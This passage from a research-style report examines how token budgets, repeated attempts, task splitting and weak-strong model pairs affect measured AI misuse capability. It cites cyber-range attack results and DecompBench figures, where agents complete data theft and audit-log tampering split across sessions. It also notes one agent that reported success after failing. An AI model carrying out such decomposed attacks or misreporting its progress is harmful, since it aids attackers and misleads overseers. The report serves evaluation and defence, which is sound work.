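| SWE-Bench Pro | 67% | 70% | 23 to 30 million |
| FrontierMath | 63% | 65% | 9 to 10 million |

Short attempts did best on questions that a model can answer without many steps. On HealthBench, a single run needs so few tokens that it leaves most of a 10-million-token budget unused, while ten runs give the model ten separate tries. On the software and mathematics tasks, splitting the budget helped only when each part was large enough for a serious attempt, and splitting a small budget made the results worse.

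The figures for ten runs apply only if someone can recognise the successful one, so a patient with no doctor to ask would miss most of the 28-point gain on HealthBench. A HealthBench answer also counted as a success if it scored above 0.38, the median of the runs' best scores. Many answers probably scored close to that threshold, and small differences between attempts could push one over it.

Newer models gained less from parallel attempts than older ones did on all five benchmarks. On FrontierMath, the three newest models did slightly better with one run of 10 million tokens than with ten runs of 1 million. If that trend has continued, a test of many short attempts suits current models less well than it suited 2025 models.

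### Breaking into computers

Long attempts help on cyber tasks because the model can try an idea on the target system, see what happens and adjust. AISI's narrow cyber tasks are mostly short exercises in which the model must exploit a weakness in a small test system to find a hidden piece of text. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a March 2026 report by AISI and the security company Irregular, examined larger token budgets. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. For about 8% of the tasks, the models succeeded only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

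With this pattern, each gain of the same size takes more tokens than the last. AISI gives the illustration of a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and 30% at 50 million. That is about 5 points per doubling, so the next 5 points would take another 50 million tokens. In the data that McFadyen and colleagues reused, all ten models were still improving on these tasks at the 50-million-token cap.

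AISI's *cyber ranges* are simulated networks that take many steps to break into. In one of them, The Last Ones, the AI attempts a 32-step attack on a small, undefended company network, ending with the theft of data from an internal database. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* covers seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With a budget of 10 million tokens, GPT-4o completed 1.7 steps on average and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 9.8. Raising the budget to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, which would turn an average of 9.8 steps into almost 16. The operator needed no special skill for this gain, and performance showed no sign of levelling off. The best single run completed 22 of the 32 steps.

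Within months, models were finishing the whole exercise. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported in May 2026 that a new version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. No model in AISI's tests up to July could finish with a budget below 30 million tokens. A test capped at 10 million tokens would therefore have recorded no completions, even by the version of Mythos Preview that finished in most attempts with a larger budget.

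Small budgets can also make unequal models look alike. In tests of open-weight models on The Last Ones, AISI found that GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. With only enough tokens to reach that step, the two models would have looked equally capable.

The strongest models of autumn 2026 are now tested on a harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates a company network with modern defences and no deliberately planted way in. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports 11 completed runs for GPT-6 Astra and 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

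Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run used 73.1 million tokens and took 15.4 hours. With a cap of 50 million tokens, at least half of these successes would have counted as failures. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, compared with a median of $168. If cost is roughly proportional to tokens, even that run used more than 20 million, so the model would probably have scored near zero with a cap of 10 million.

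These results measure ability under favourable conditions. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than the designers intended. Real systems can be harder. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes a test on real software and hardware with no planted weaknesses. GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol but left most of the medium and hard challenges unsolved.

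### Why the longest tasks fail first

AISI compared the time a skilled person needs for a task with the fewest tokens that any model had used to solve it. The comparison covered 78 of its own cyber tasks and 211 software tasks from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents. The relation was roughly a power law,

$$\text{tokens} \propto (\text{human time})^{b}$$

with b between about 0.7 and 1.0. If b is 1, a task that takes a person twice as long needs twice as many tokens. If b is 0.7, it needs about 1.6 times as many.

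A fixed token budget therefore limits how long a task a model can finish. Suppose tasks need at least 1 million tokens per hour of human work. With a budget of 2.5 million, a model gets a full attempt at a one-hour task but can't finish a four-hour one, and the results don't distinguish this failure from a lack of ability. For example, under a cap of 2.5 million tokens, GPT-5.5 succeeded every time on five of the six longest tasks in AISI's narrow suite. When AISI removed the cap, the model solved the sixth every time too.

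The relation is loose, though. AISI's rule of thumb is that a task needs thousands of tokens if it takes a person a minute, millions if it takes an hour and billions if it takes a week. These figures rise faster than the fitted exponents imply, so they are only rough. Models can also come to need fewer tokens. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt within 2.5 million tokens, although each would take a human expert at least eight hours.

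The human times are also uncertain. AISI estimated that The Last Ones would take an expert 14 hours in its paper on the cyber ranges, and roughly 20 hours in its July post. With the fitted exponents, using the higher estimate raises the predicted token requirement by 28% to 43%. The early run that completed 22 of the 32 steps (69%) had done only about 6 of the 14 hours of work in the paper's estimate. Counting steps can therefore make an unfinished attack look closer to success than it is.

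Researchers often summarise results of this kind as a *time horizon*. A model's 80% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a person would take, that it completes 80% of the time. For the best models on narrow cyber tasks, AISI estimates a horizon of roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million.

The direction of this change is more certain than its size. In May, the longest task in the suite took 12 hours, so a 14-hour horizon is an extrapolation unless AISI has since added longer tasks. AISI wrote at the time that without the 2.5-million cap, success rates were too high to calculate horizons. The 2-hour figure is also hard to reconcile with Mythos Preview's perfect record on tasks of eight hours or more under the same cap. Part of the gap may arise because a fitted horizon also depends on failures at shorter tasks, but six long tasks are very few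 to base an estimate on.

Changing the budget can also change how fast AI seems to be improving. If a larger budget multiplied every model's horizon by seven, the horizons would be longer but would still double equally often. But newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones do. For models released in the year to July 2026, AISI found that the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. The institute had earlier estimated that horizons at the smaller budget were doubling every 4.7 months. A trend 60% steeper than that would double about every three months, which makes a seventeenfold rise in a year instead of a sixfold one. (The 60% figure covers a shorter period than the 4.7-month estimate, so this only illustrates the size of the effect.)

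McFadyen and colleagues compared results task by task to find the source of the newer models' advantage. Newer models solved harder tasks and, on every benchmark except HealthBench, solved them more consistently, but they didn't always use fewer tokens. Low budgets hide much of this progress because hard tasks often take the most tokens.

Fixed budgets are still useful. AISI kept its 2.5-million cap so that it could compare new models with old ones and so that the best models would still fail some tasks. A test with a small fixed budget can show which of two models does better on that budget, but not how much either could do with a larger one.

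### What a long run costs

Using twenty times the tokens still costs little. AISI's cyber runs, capped at 50 million tokens, cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Irregular capped its runs at 1,000 steps and paid less than $1 on average for easier challenges, up to $20 for most hard ones and close to $100 for a few. The Zero Energy runs cost more, with a median of $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Zorz.

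Careful testing is expensive because it takes many runs. Running 71 tasks five times each at $10 a run costs $3,550 for one model under one set of conditions. An attacker with a single target pays for one run at a time and can stop at the first success, so they can often afford to spend more on each attempt than a tester can.

Prices also differ between models. A 100-million-token run on one of AISI's ranges cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, according to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. One Opus run costs as much as 71 DeepSeek runs. But DeepSeek V4-Pro didn't get as far on The Last Ones, and 71 runs are no better than one if the model never gets past a certain step.

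Irregular suggests measuring the *cost per success*, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. An invented example compares 100 runs at each of three token caps. At 1 million tokens, the runs cost $1 each and one succeeds, so a success costs $100. At 10 million, they cost $6 on average and 20 succeed, so a success costs $30. At 50 million, they cost $20 on average and 25 succeed, so the cost per success rises to $80, because many runs continue long after a fatal mistake. AISI and Irregular found in their own data that the cost per success falls and then rises as the cap increases. Someone with many interchangeable targets would choose the middle cap and move on after each failure. For someone who cares about one particular target, the largest cap may be worth paying for, because five more runs succeed than at the middle cap.

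### What more tokens don't provide

Many failed runs in the June study ended before using all their tokens. Even with feedback, 46% of the runs on Humanity's Last Exam stopped because the model kept resubmitting an answer it had been told was wrong. Only 4% ran out of tokens. A larger budget would have done little to help a model stuck in this loop, but a person might have noticed and suggested another approach. Zorz reports that AISI says human steering could improve on the Zero Energy results, and that the institute didn't measure how much the models could help a human attacker.

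A person can also supply missing facts, such as the data sheet for the robot builder's new circuit board. The models in the June study had no search engine or other tools for the medical and general-knowledge questions, and a few words of outside information might have helped more than millions of tokens of further reasoning.

The models also carried nothing over from one run to the next, whereas people keep the parts that work. Suppose a program has three stages that take 4 million tokens each, and each run is capped at 10 million. Every run finishes two stages and reaches the cap during the third, so five runs give a score of zero. A person who saves the two finished stages from the first run can complete the third in a second run, using 14 million tokens in total.

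## How can harmless answers add up to harmful help?

Extra attempts and tokens help with tasks that a model is willing to do. If it refuses a harmful task, a persistent person can try a *decomposition attack*, in which they split the task into requests that each look harmless, make each request separately, and combine the answers. Unlike a jailbreak, this doesn't require the model to give an answer that its developer has forbidden, so it can work even on a model that resists every jailbreak.

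Suppose Maya's family is planning a surprise party for her on Saturday, and everyone has promised not to tell her. If she asks her brother about a party, he refuses to answer. Tricking him into admitting it would be like a jailbreak. But she can also ask him whether he is free on Saturday evening, and he says he is busy. She asks to borrow her aunt's folding table, but her aunt needs it. She invites a friend to the cinema, but the friend can't come. They have all kept their promise, and Maya is now fairly sure that there will be a party.

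Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues gave an early account of this idea in *LLM Censorship* (2023), calling it "mosaic prompts". Their example was ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files so that an attacker can demand payment for unlocking them. Many of its functions also appear in ordinary programs, so a user could ask for them one at a time. The user would still have to know or learn how to combine them. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that filtering can't guarantee safety without severely limiting a model's usefulness, and they recommend measures from computer security, such as access controls and user monitoring.

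### Measuring what the attacker learns

A test that checks each answer for forbidden content would give Maya's family a perfect score. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Breach by a Thousand Leaks*, propose measuring what the attacker learns instead. They distinguish a *security adversary*, who wants the model to produce a forbidden output, from an *inferential adversary*, who wants the answer to a forbidden question and doesn't care which outputs reveal it. Their measure of leakage is

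$$\text{leakage} = p_{\text{after}} \ln\frac{p_{\text{after}}}{p_{\text{before}}}$$

Here p_before is the probability that the attacker assigns to the correct answer before questioning the model, and p_after is the probability afterwards. If Maya's belief in a party rises from 0.1 to 0.9, the leakage is 0.9 × ln 9, or 1.98. If it rises from 0.001 to 0.009, the leakage is 0.009 × ln 9, or 0.02. Her belief grows ninefold in both cases, so the logarithm is the same. Multiplying by the final belief makes the leakage much larger in the first case, where she ends up nearly certain, than in the second, where she still has almost no idea.

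The measure also accounts for what the attacker already knew, as uplift does. If Maya was 80% sure of the right day before asking and 90% sure afterwards, the leakage is 0.11. If the answers make her confident of the wrong day, her belief in the right one falls and the leakage is negative.

Glukhov and colleagues tested this on multiple-choice questions from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which uses questions about biology, chemistry and computer security as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They kept 744 questions that automatic filters flagged as unsafe, so a user who asked one directly would have got no answer. A small attacker model could send a larger model up to six messages, in two rounds of three, before choosing one of the four options. The researchers compared splitting with PAIR, a common jailbreak in which an attacker model keeps rewriting its request until it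 succeeds.

In one biology example, the attacker model initially assigned a probability of 10% to the correct option and 84% to a wrong one. Asking three general questions about the options raised the correct option's probability to 98.5%, while the jailbreak raised it to 80%. Splitting also did better than the jailbreak on average, even against a version of Llama 3.1 70B that the researchers had trained to forget much of the material. That training had cut the model's own WMDP score from 66% to 37.5%.

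An earlier version of the paper, *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (2024), gives average leakage for two attacker models in two subjects.

| Attacker model | Subject | Splitting | Jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Biology | 0.95 | 0.43 |
| Mistral 7B | Chemistry | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Biology | 0.59 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Chemistry | 0.38 | 0.16 |

Assuming natural logarithms, a leakage of 0.95 corresponds to moving from a one-in-four guess to a belief of about 81%, and a leakage of 0.43 to a belief of about 55%. The difference for Mistral 7B in chemistry could easily be chance (p = 0.32), but the other three differences are statistically significant.

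These results show that a model can leak answers without breaking any rule, but they probably don't show how much a real attacker would gain. The attacker could use the options in a multiple-choice question to decide what to ask, as it did in the biology example, where each of the three questions was about one option. Someone with an open-ended problem has no such list. The models date from 2024, and the attackers were small even then. A better attacker might split questions more skilfully, but it would also already know more of the answers, so there would be less for the other model to leak. Experts also hadn't judged the WMDP questions to be dangerous in themselves.

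The number of queries an attacker needs also depends on how much each reply reveals. Kaneko and Baldwin (2025) measured this in *Bits Leaked per Query*, testing seven models against jailbreaks and two other attacks, though not task splitting. Attackers who saw only the answers needed about a thousand queries. Those who also saw the model's probabilities for each word needed about a hundred, and those who saw its full reasoning needed a few dozen.

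### What a guarantee would cost honest users

Maya's family could protect the secret completely by refusing to discuss Saturday, but then a neighbour who only wants to know whether the street will be noisy would get no answer either. Glukhov and colleagues prove a general version of this for a provider that limits the expected leakage from any single answer to ε, whichever forbidden question the attacker has in mind. If an honest user's question largely overlaps with a forbidden one, the user can't learn much more than ε from the answer. The neighbour's question overlaps with Maya's. Someone who asks the aunt for a soup recipe loses nothing, because the recipe has no bearing on the party.

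The limit on each answer must be stricter when the attacker can ask many questions. If each answer leaks at most ε, then k answers leak at most kε, plus a term for any extra information that comes from how the answers relate to each other. Ignoring that term, a provider that wants to keep total leakage below 1 over twenty questions must keep each answer's leakage below 0.05.

The 2024 version describes a simple way to do this. The model gives its real answer with probability t and otherwise returns a blank, where t is ε divided by the leakage of the most revealing answer it could give. If that answer would leak 1, then t is 0.05 and the model answers one request in twenty, so honest users lose 95% of the value wherever the provider applies the rule. Retrying after a blank doesn't get around the limit, because each retry counts as one of the twenty questions.

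No provider would run a service like this. The proof covers only a guarantee against the worst possible question and measures an honest user's benefit only by how much they learn, so it doesn't show that every useful safeguard would reduce that benefit as much. It also assumes the provider treats everyone alike and ignores what they asked before. A provider that can verify that a user works in a hospital laboratory could give that user fuller answers. A provider also has to specify which answers are forbidden and what attackers might already believe, which would be hard in practice.

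*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many honest requests a service would have to refuse to stop attackers from completing programming tasks piece by piece. The researchers assume that the service can't distinguish an attacker's request for a piece of code from an honest user's request for the same piece. Blocking one essential piece is enough to stop a task, so the service refuses the fewest honest requests by blocking the essential piece that the fewest honest users want. Across 91 tasks and 11,393 honest requests for the same pieces, stopping a quarter of the tasks meant refusing 2.2% of the honest requests, and stopping all the tasks meant refusing 17.5%.

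These figures are a best case for the defender, because they assume that it recognises every piece perfectly and that the attacker tries only once. However, they cover only honest requests that overlap with an attack, which may be a small share of all traffic. The burden on honest users can also fall if the provider can tell which requests come from the same person.

### Do better models make splitting more dangerous?

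A relative who knows every detail of the party can give Maya more away through innocent answers than one who knows little. The same may be true of models. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks*, prove a bound that connects how well a model predicts text with what an attacker can assemble from its answers:

$$|R - R^*| \le \sqrt{\frac{k\Delta}{2}}$$

- k is the number of permitted questions that the attacker asks, each in a separate conversation.
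- R is the probability that the combined answers amount to something forbidden.
- R* is the same probability if the answers came from an ideal imitator of the training data, which would answer each question exactly as the data imply.
- Δ is the model's average *excess loss* on one answer: how much worse it predicts the ideal imitator's answers than the ideal imitator does, in units of natural logarithms.

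The proof has three steps. First, since the conversations are separate, the differences between model and ideal add up to kΔ over k answers. Second, combining the answers can't increase that total, whatever method the attacker uses. Third, by a standard result called Pinsker's inequality, if two distributions differ by D on this scale, the probability of any outcome differs by at most the square root of D/2.

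With five questions and an excess loss Δ of 0.1, the bound is √0.25, or 0.5. If the ideal imitator's answers produced something forbidden 60% of the time, the real model's answers could do so between 10% and 100% of the time. To bring the two within 5 percentage points, Δ would have to fall to 0.001. That is hard to achieve because Δ covers a whole answer. An excess loss of 0.01 per token over a 100-token answer gives a Δ of 1. The bound is then about 1.6, which rules nothing out because two probabilities can't differ by more than 1.

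The bound also doesn't imply that risk rises with model size. As a model improves, its risk gets closer to R*, which may be higher or lower than the current level. If the training data lack the ingredients for a harmful result, R* is low. Safety training complicates this because it moves a model away from imitating its data.

In one experiment, Liao and colleagues trained very small models on separate facts taken from 100 how-to articles but withheld the instructions. The larger of these models assigned a higher probability to the missing instructions. This supports the idea that models can piece together something that never appears whole in their training data, though these models were far too small to be much evidence about commercial ones.

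The main experiment used 600 harmful goals, 50 in each of 12 areas. A 14-billion-parameter model with its refusals removed split each goal into five questions and later combined the answers. The researchers varied only the model that answered the questions. Four other models then compared the results in pairs, and a result won if at least three of them judged it more helpful for the goal. Within the Qwen and Gemma families, larger models generally beat smaller ones.

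The final results were also rated separately, from 0 to 1, on how specific and convincing they were. The three Qwen models averaged 0.85, 0.94 and 0.96 in order of size. The three Gemma models averaged 0.91, 0.95 and 0.95. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored highest, at 0.98.

Qwen's smallest model, with only 0.6 billion parameters, scored a suspiciously high 0.85. Depending on the judge, 69% to 90% of ratings were the maximum, so the judges may have been too generous to tell good help from poor. The joining model may also have added its own knowledge, although its instructions forbade this. Liao and colleagues didn't test what that model could do without any answers, or compare splitting with asking for the whole goal directly. The experiment therefore gives some evidence that larger models answer the parts more usefully, but it doesn't measure how much splitting adds to what an attacker already has.

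The judges also often disagreed. When they compared the largest Qwen model with GPT-5.2, at least three of the four picked the same winner for 81% of goals, but all four did for only 20.5%. Their agreement was 0.07 for this pair and no higher than 0.43 for any other, on a standard scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. No human experts checked the verdicts.

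### Refusing and answering at once

A model can decline a request and still give useful information. Maya's brother might say "I can't talk about Saturday", which tells her a lot. Liao and colleagues had a model sort all 24,000 answers to the split questions into full refusals, partial refusals and answers with no refusal. A partial refusal contains a warning or a refusal along with some relevant information. In one example, GPT-5.2 declined to help sustain a false emergency alert and then listed what makes genuine public warnings credible.

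GPT-5.2 refused partially 19.2% of the time, the highest rate of the eight models, but refused fully only 1.8% of the time. DeepSeek-Chat had the highest rate of full refusals, 11.1%, and did comparatively poorly in the pairwise contests. Liao and colleagues infer that full refusals leave the attacker with little to combine, while partial refusals can still supply useful pieces.

This is plausible, but the researchers didn't test it directly. GPT-5.2 answered 79% of the questions without any refusal, so the partially refused answers may have contributed little to its strong results. Removing those answers and checking whether the final results got worse would test this directly. The emergency-alert question still mentioned a false alert, so at least some of the supposedly neutral questions revealed the purpose. Splitting the task better might have avoided some of the refusals.

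### Agents that carry out the parts

AI agents can both explain the steps of a task and carry them out. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) introduces DecompBench, a test of what happens when someone splits a harmful task across an agent's separate sessions. It has 253 tasks, set in a simulated company with a working database, code repository, chat system and file store. The tasks include stealing data, altering financial records and tampering with audit logs. The researchers designed each task as a series of interdependent steps, none of which achieves the harmful goal alone.

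GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, split each task into three to nine subtasks, six on average. To check that these looked harmless, the researchers showed each one on its own to three guard models trained to flag harmful requests. The guards labelled about 97% of the 1,522 subtasks as harmless. For a sample of 150 subtasks, a human annotator agreed with the guards 95% to 99% of the time. This is good evidence that most of the subtasks look harmless when read alone. However, about 3% of them, roughly 46, didn't pass. If each came from a different task, up to 18% of the tasks would contain a subtask that a guard model could catch.

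The researchers gave each agent either the whole task at once or the subtasks one by one. In the split version, they cleared the agent's memory after every subtask but kept its changes to the company's systems. They counted a task as completed only if the agent made every required change, and as refused if it declined any part.

| Agent | Whole: refused | Whole: completed | Split: refused | Split: completed |
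|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 88% | 0% | 6% | 68% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90% | 0% | 6% | 68% |
| GPT-5 | 93% | 0% | 9% | 64% |
| GLM-5.3 | 90% | 3% | 6% | 53% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94% | 0% | 17% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96% | 0% | 15% | 43% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 24% | 16% | 2% | 32% |

A test that used only whole tasks would have recorded almost no successful misuse for six of the seven agents. After splitting, those six completed 43% to 68% of the tasks. Split tasks usually failed because the agent made an error in carrying them out. Refusals accounted for 3% to 32% of the failures, depending on the agent.

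In two comparisons here, the more capable agent did less harm. GPT-5.6 Sol's completion rate on split tasks was 20 percentage points lower than that of the much smaller GPT-5-mini, and Claude Opus 5's was 25 points lower than Claude Haiku 4.5's. More frequent refusals can explain at most about half of the first gap and a third of the second. Kothamasu and colleagues, who read records of the runs, attribute the rest to overthinking. The link between size and danger that Liao and colleagues found therefore doesn't always hold for agents.

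Splitting may also have made the tasks easier. Qwen3-Coder-30B refused 24% of the whole tasks but completed 16%, so it must have tried and failed at most of them. Its completion rate doubled when GPT-4o had worked out the steps. On the multiple-choice biology questions in the first section, by contrast, splitting lowered accuracy if the model was willing to answer. Planning matters more in a long computer task, and a list of short instructions supplies part of the plan.

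DecompBench can't fully separate the two effects. As a control, the researchers gave the whole tasks to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with its refusals removed, and it completed none. The tasks are too hard for that model when it has to plan them itself, but the researchers didn't test it on the split versions. If it could complete many of those, an attacker would have little need for the stronger agents. Measuring what the stronger agents add, which is also the central issue in pairing a weak model with a strong one, requires comparing them with the Llama model on the same subtasks.

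How much splitting helps also depends on the tasks. The researchers split the 365 tasks in MT-AgentRisk, a test not designed for splitting, and completion rose from 33% to 49% for GPT-5-mini and from 32% to 45% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Both agents had gained 68 points on DecompBench. The gains on MT-AgentRisk were smaller partly because the agents refused fewer of the undivided tasks, which left less room for improvement. But the agents also refused more of the tasks after splitting, 24% and 20% compared with about 6% on DecompBench, which suggests that the MT-AgentRisk tasks were harder to divide into harmless-looking parts.

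### Tasks that resist splitting

Some questions can't be split into useful parts. Maya can work out from her relatives' plans for Saturday that there will be a party, but she can't work out from them which book her aunt has wrapped for her. Glukhov and colleagues found the same problem with a chemistry question about how much of a toxic gas is dangerous, where the attacker model's only sub-question was the original question, slightly reworded. They suspect that such purely factual questions are one reason splitting worked less well in chemistry than in biology.

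Other questions need context that the parts leave out. One computer-security question was about what a long program would print. The attacker model wrote questions about the values of particular variables but didn't include the program, and the larger model replied that it couldn't see any code. Including the program would have fixed this, but each part would then have contained most of the original question. If the context itself makes a request look dangerous, the attacker has to choose between a part the model can't answer and one it may refuse.

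A part of a split task can also be plainly harmful on its own. DecompBench's designers started from neutral actions, such as adding a row to a database. Once they filled in the real names and values, some became openly harmful, such as adding a backdated entry to an audit log. The tasks needed further work before the parts looked harmless, and the roughly 3% that the guard models flagged may be cases where this failed. Splitting probably works least well on a task whose essential step has no ordinary use, because a model can refuse that step with almost no effect on honest users.

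Tasks whose parts depend closely on one another can be split, but they fail easily. In one DecompBench task, the agent had to get information from each of several simulated employees in turn. It misread one reply and passed on the wrong value, so every later step failed, although it reported success throughout. For GPT-5-mini, 57% of the failures due to execution errors began in the last third of the subtasks. But tasks with more subtasks didn't consistently fail more often. The number of parts may matter less than how much each relies on the others, although the longer and shorter tasks also differed in other ways.

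Sun and colleagues roughly estimated how often splitting works for programs. They started with 491 invented cyber programming tasks that two commercial models had refused. An attacker model with its refusals removed divided each task into two to six functions, requested each function separately and assembled the results. Automatic tests checked every function and then the finished program. This produced working programs for 262 of the tasks, or 53%. The others failed because a function or the assembled program didn't work. The attacker model made only one plan per task and requested each function once, so a person who could see which test failed and ask again would probably have completed more tasks.

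## What can several models do together that one cannot?

In most of the experiments on splitting, one model divided the task and joined the answers, while another answered the parts. The same arrangement has ordinary uses. Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* (2026) describes a feature in which a cheaper model carries out a whole task and queries a stronger one for guidance when it gets stuck. According to Daily Dose of Data Science's *advisor strategy in agents*, such a pair scored 2.7 points higher on one programming benchmark than the cheaper model alone and cost 11.9% less per task. Customers choose the weaker model for its price, whereas someone with a harmful goal chooses it because it doesn't refuse, and needs the stronger one only for parts that are too hard for it.

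Suppose Leo wants to give his parents a fake letter from his school cancelling parents' evening. His older sister writes well but won't help him deceive anyone. His little brother will do anything Leo asks but can barely spell. Leo gets his sister to write a polite letter cancelling a football club meeting, then has his brother change the names. His sister has done the hard but harmless part, leaving his brother only the easy part that she would have refused to do.

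A simple calculation shows when this pays. Suppose a task has one hard, harmless part and one easy, harmful part. The strong model succeeds at the hard part with probability s and refuses the easy part. The weak model succeeds at the hard part with probability h and at the easy part with probability e. If the parts are independent, the weak model alone completes the task with probability h × e and the pair with probability s × e, so

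$$\text{uplift} = e\,(s - h)$$

The table uses invented figures for three weak models, each working with a strong model that gets the hard part right 90% of the time.

| Weak model | Hard part | Easy part | Whole task, alone | Whole task, as a pair | Uplift in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 5% | 30% | 1.5% | 27% | 25.5 |
| Middling | 5% | 90% | 4.5% | 81% | 76.5 |
| Good | 80% | 95% | 76% | 85.5% | 9.5 |

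The strong model alone scores zero in every row. Someone who tested it and the middling weak model separately would record 0% and 4.5%, and would have no reason to expect the two to score 81% together. The strong model adds most when the weak model can do the easy part but not the hard one. It adds less when the weak model also fails at the easy part, and even less when the weak model needs little help.

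### The first experiments with pairs

*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) gave the idea a formal threat model. An attacker has access to a set of models. At each turn, the attacker reviews all the earlier requests and answers, chooses a model and sends it a new request. The attacker wins as soon as an output passes a fixed test, such as being a working malicious program, and loses if none does within a fixed number of turns. With only one model, this is an ordinary misuse test with retries.

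The threat model also has to limit what the attacker can do alone, because an attacker who can already produce the harmful output could have a model copy it. Jones and colleagues argue that such a limit is realistic when an attack has to run automatically, with a strategy fixed in advance, or when the task is beyond any human. Their experiments mostly cover automatic attacks, so they don't measure what a person could add by adapting the plan during the attack.

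The main experiment had 300 tasks, each asking for a working program with a particular deliberate security flaw. In each pair, the strong model wrote a sound program and the weak model then added the flaw. GPT-4 judged whether the result worked and contained the flaw. The researchers also had each model do both parts itself, to check whether splitting alone could explain any gain.

| Weak model | Alone, whole task | Alone, both parts | With Claude 3 Opus |
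|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0% | 0% | 10.0% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0% | 0% | 4.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 2.0% | 3.3% | 42.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 24.3% | 17.0% | 49.7% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25.3% | 16.3% | 31.3% |

Claude 3 Opus, the strongest model in the study, scored zero alone, whether it was given the whole task or the two parts. The best-known result is the 42.7% that Llama 2 70B and Opus scored together. When Llama did both parts itself, it refused only 3% of the time but succeeded only 3.3% of the time, so it failed mostly because it lacked the ability, not because it refused. For the two Mistral models, splitting the task without a strong model made the results worse.

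Some pairs gained little, for different reasons. Llama 2 13B produced no program in 84% of its attempts with Opus, apparently because it refused. When it did produce one, it succeeded about a quarter of the time. An attacker would have done better to remove its refusals or choose another model. Mixtral was already fairly good at the whole task, scoring 25.3% alone. It scored 24.3% with Claude 3 Haiku, the smallest of the strong models, and its 6-point gain with Opus could be chance.

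In this experiment, Claude wrote the tasks and GPT-4 judged the results, and no security professional checked GPT-4's verdicts. A smaller experiment suggests that the effect doesn't depend on an automated judge. The researchers used an image model that refuses to draw nudity to make pictures of clothed adults in unlikely settings, then had a weaker model edit them. They labelled the results themselves in shuffled order, without knowing which method had produced each picture. The two models together succeeded 30% of the time, while neither succeeded more than 2% of the time alone.

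The weak model has a harder time when it must work out for itself what to ask. In a test with 130 hacking programs, Mixtral's success rate rose from 10.8% alone to 21.5% with Opus. Mistral 7B, which did so well at adding flaws to finished programs, rose only from 2.3% to 5.4%. These models are all long out of date, so the pattern matters more than the percentages.

### Questions that should need both models

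We can learn little about present risk from an experiment of this kind if the strong model would do the whole task when asked. Brown and colleagues point out that newer strong models, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, don't refuse the example tasks in the earlier study. They also note that Jones and colleagues didn't compare splitting with established jailbreaks. They try to fix both problems with their own test, *Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses*.

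The first section described the three criteria that reduced thousands of candidate questions to fifty on biology. The weak model had to be unable to answer the question, since otherwise the attacker wouldn't need a strong one. Strong models had to refuse it, since otherwise the attacker could ask them directly. And a strong model without refusals had to be able to answer it, since otherwise a failed attack could just mean that nobody knew the answer. The refusal filter alone removed more than two-thirds of the questions that had passed the check on answers.

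Each attack could call the strong model up to twelve times per question. The weak model was Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The researchers tried four jailbreaks and two versions of splitting, one of which used a weak model with extra training in dividing up questions. The table gives the best result for jailbreaks and the best for splitting.

| Strong model | Asked directly | Best of four jailbreaks | Better of two splitting methods |
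|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 50.6% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 68.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.0% | 70.7% | 74.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 46.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0% | 67.3% | 65.6% |
| o3-mini | 77.7% | 86.1% | 82.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 82.0% |

Splitting was clearly better than the jailbreaks on GPT-5 and o3. The simpler version of splitting reached 45.3% on GPT-5. On GPT-4o and the two Claude models, the difference was small enough to be chance, and on o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, ordinary jailbreaks did at least as well. But splitting may keep working when jailbreaks stop. GPT-5 resisted jailbreaks far better than any other model in the test, yet it answered 48.3% of the sub-questions, many times its rate on whole questions.

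In *Magnet*, a study from August 2026, dividing work among separate sessions raised success for some models and made no meaningful difference for others.

### How much did GPT-5 add?

Much of the 49-point rise from 1.3% to 50.6% comes from counting refusals as wrong answers, so the rise overstates the uplift to an attacker. After a refusal, an attacker would at least guess, which gets about 25% right when there are four options, or ask a model that doesn't refuse.

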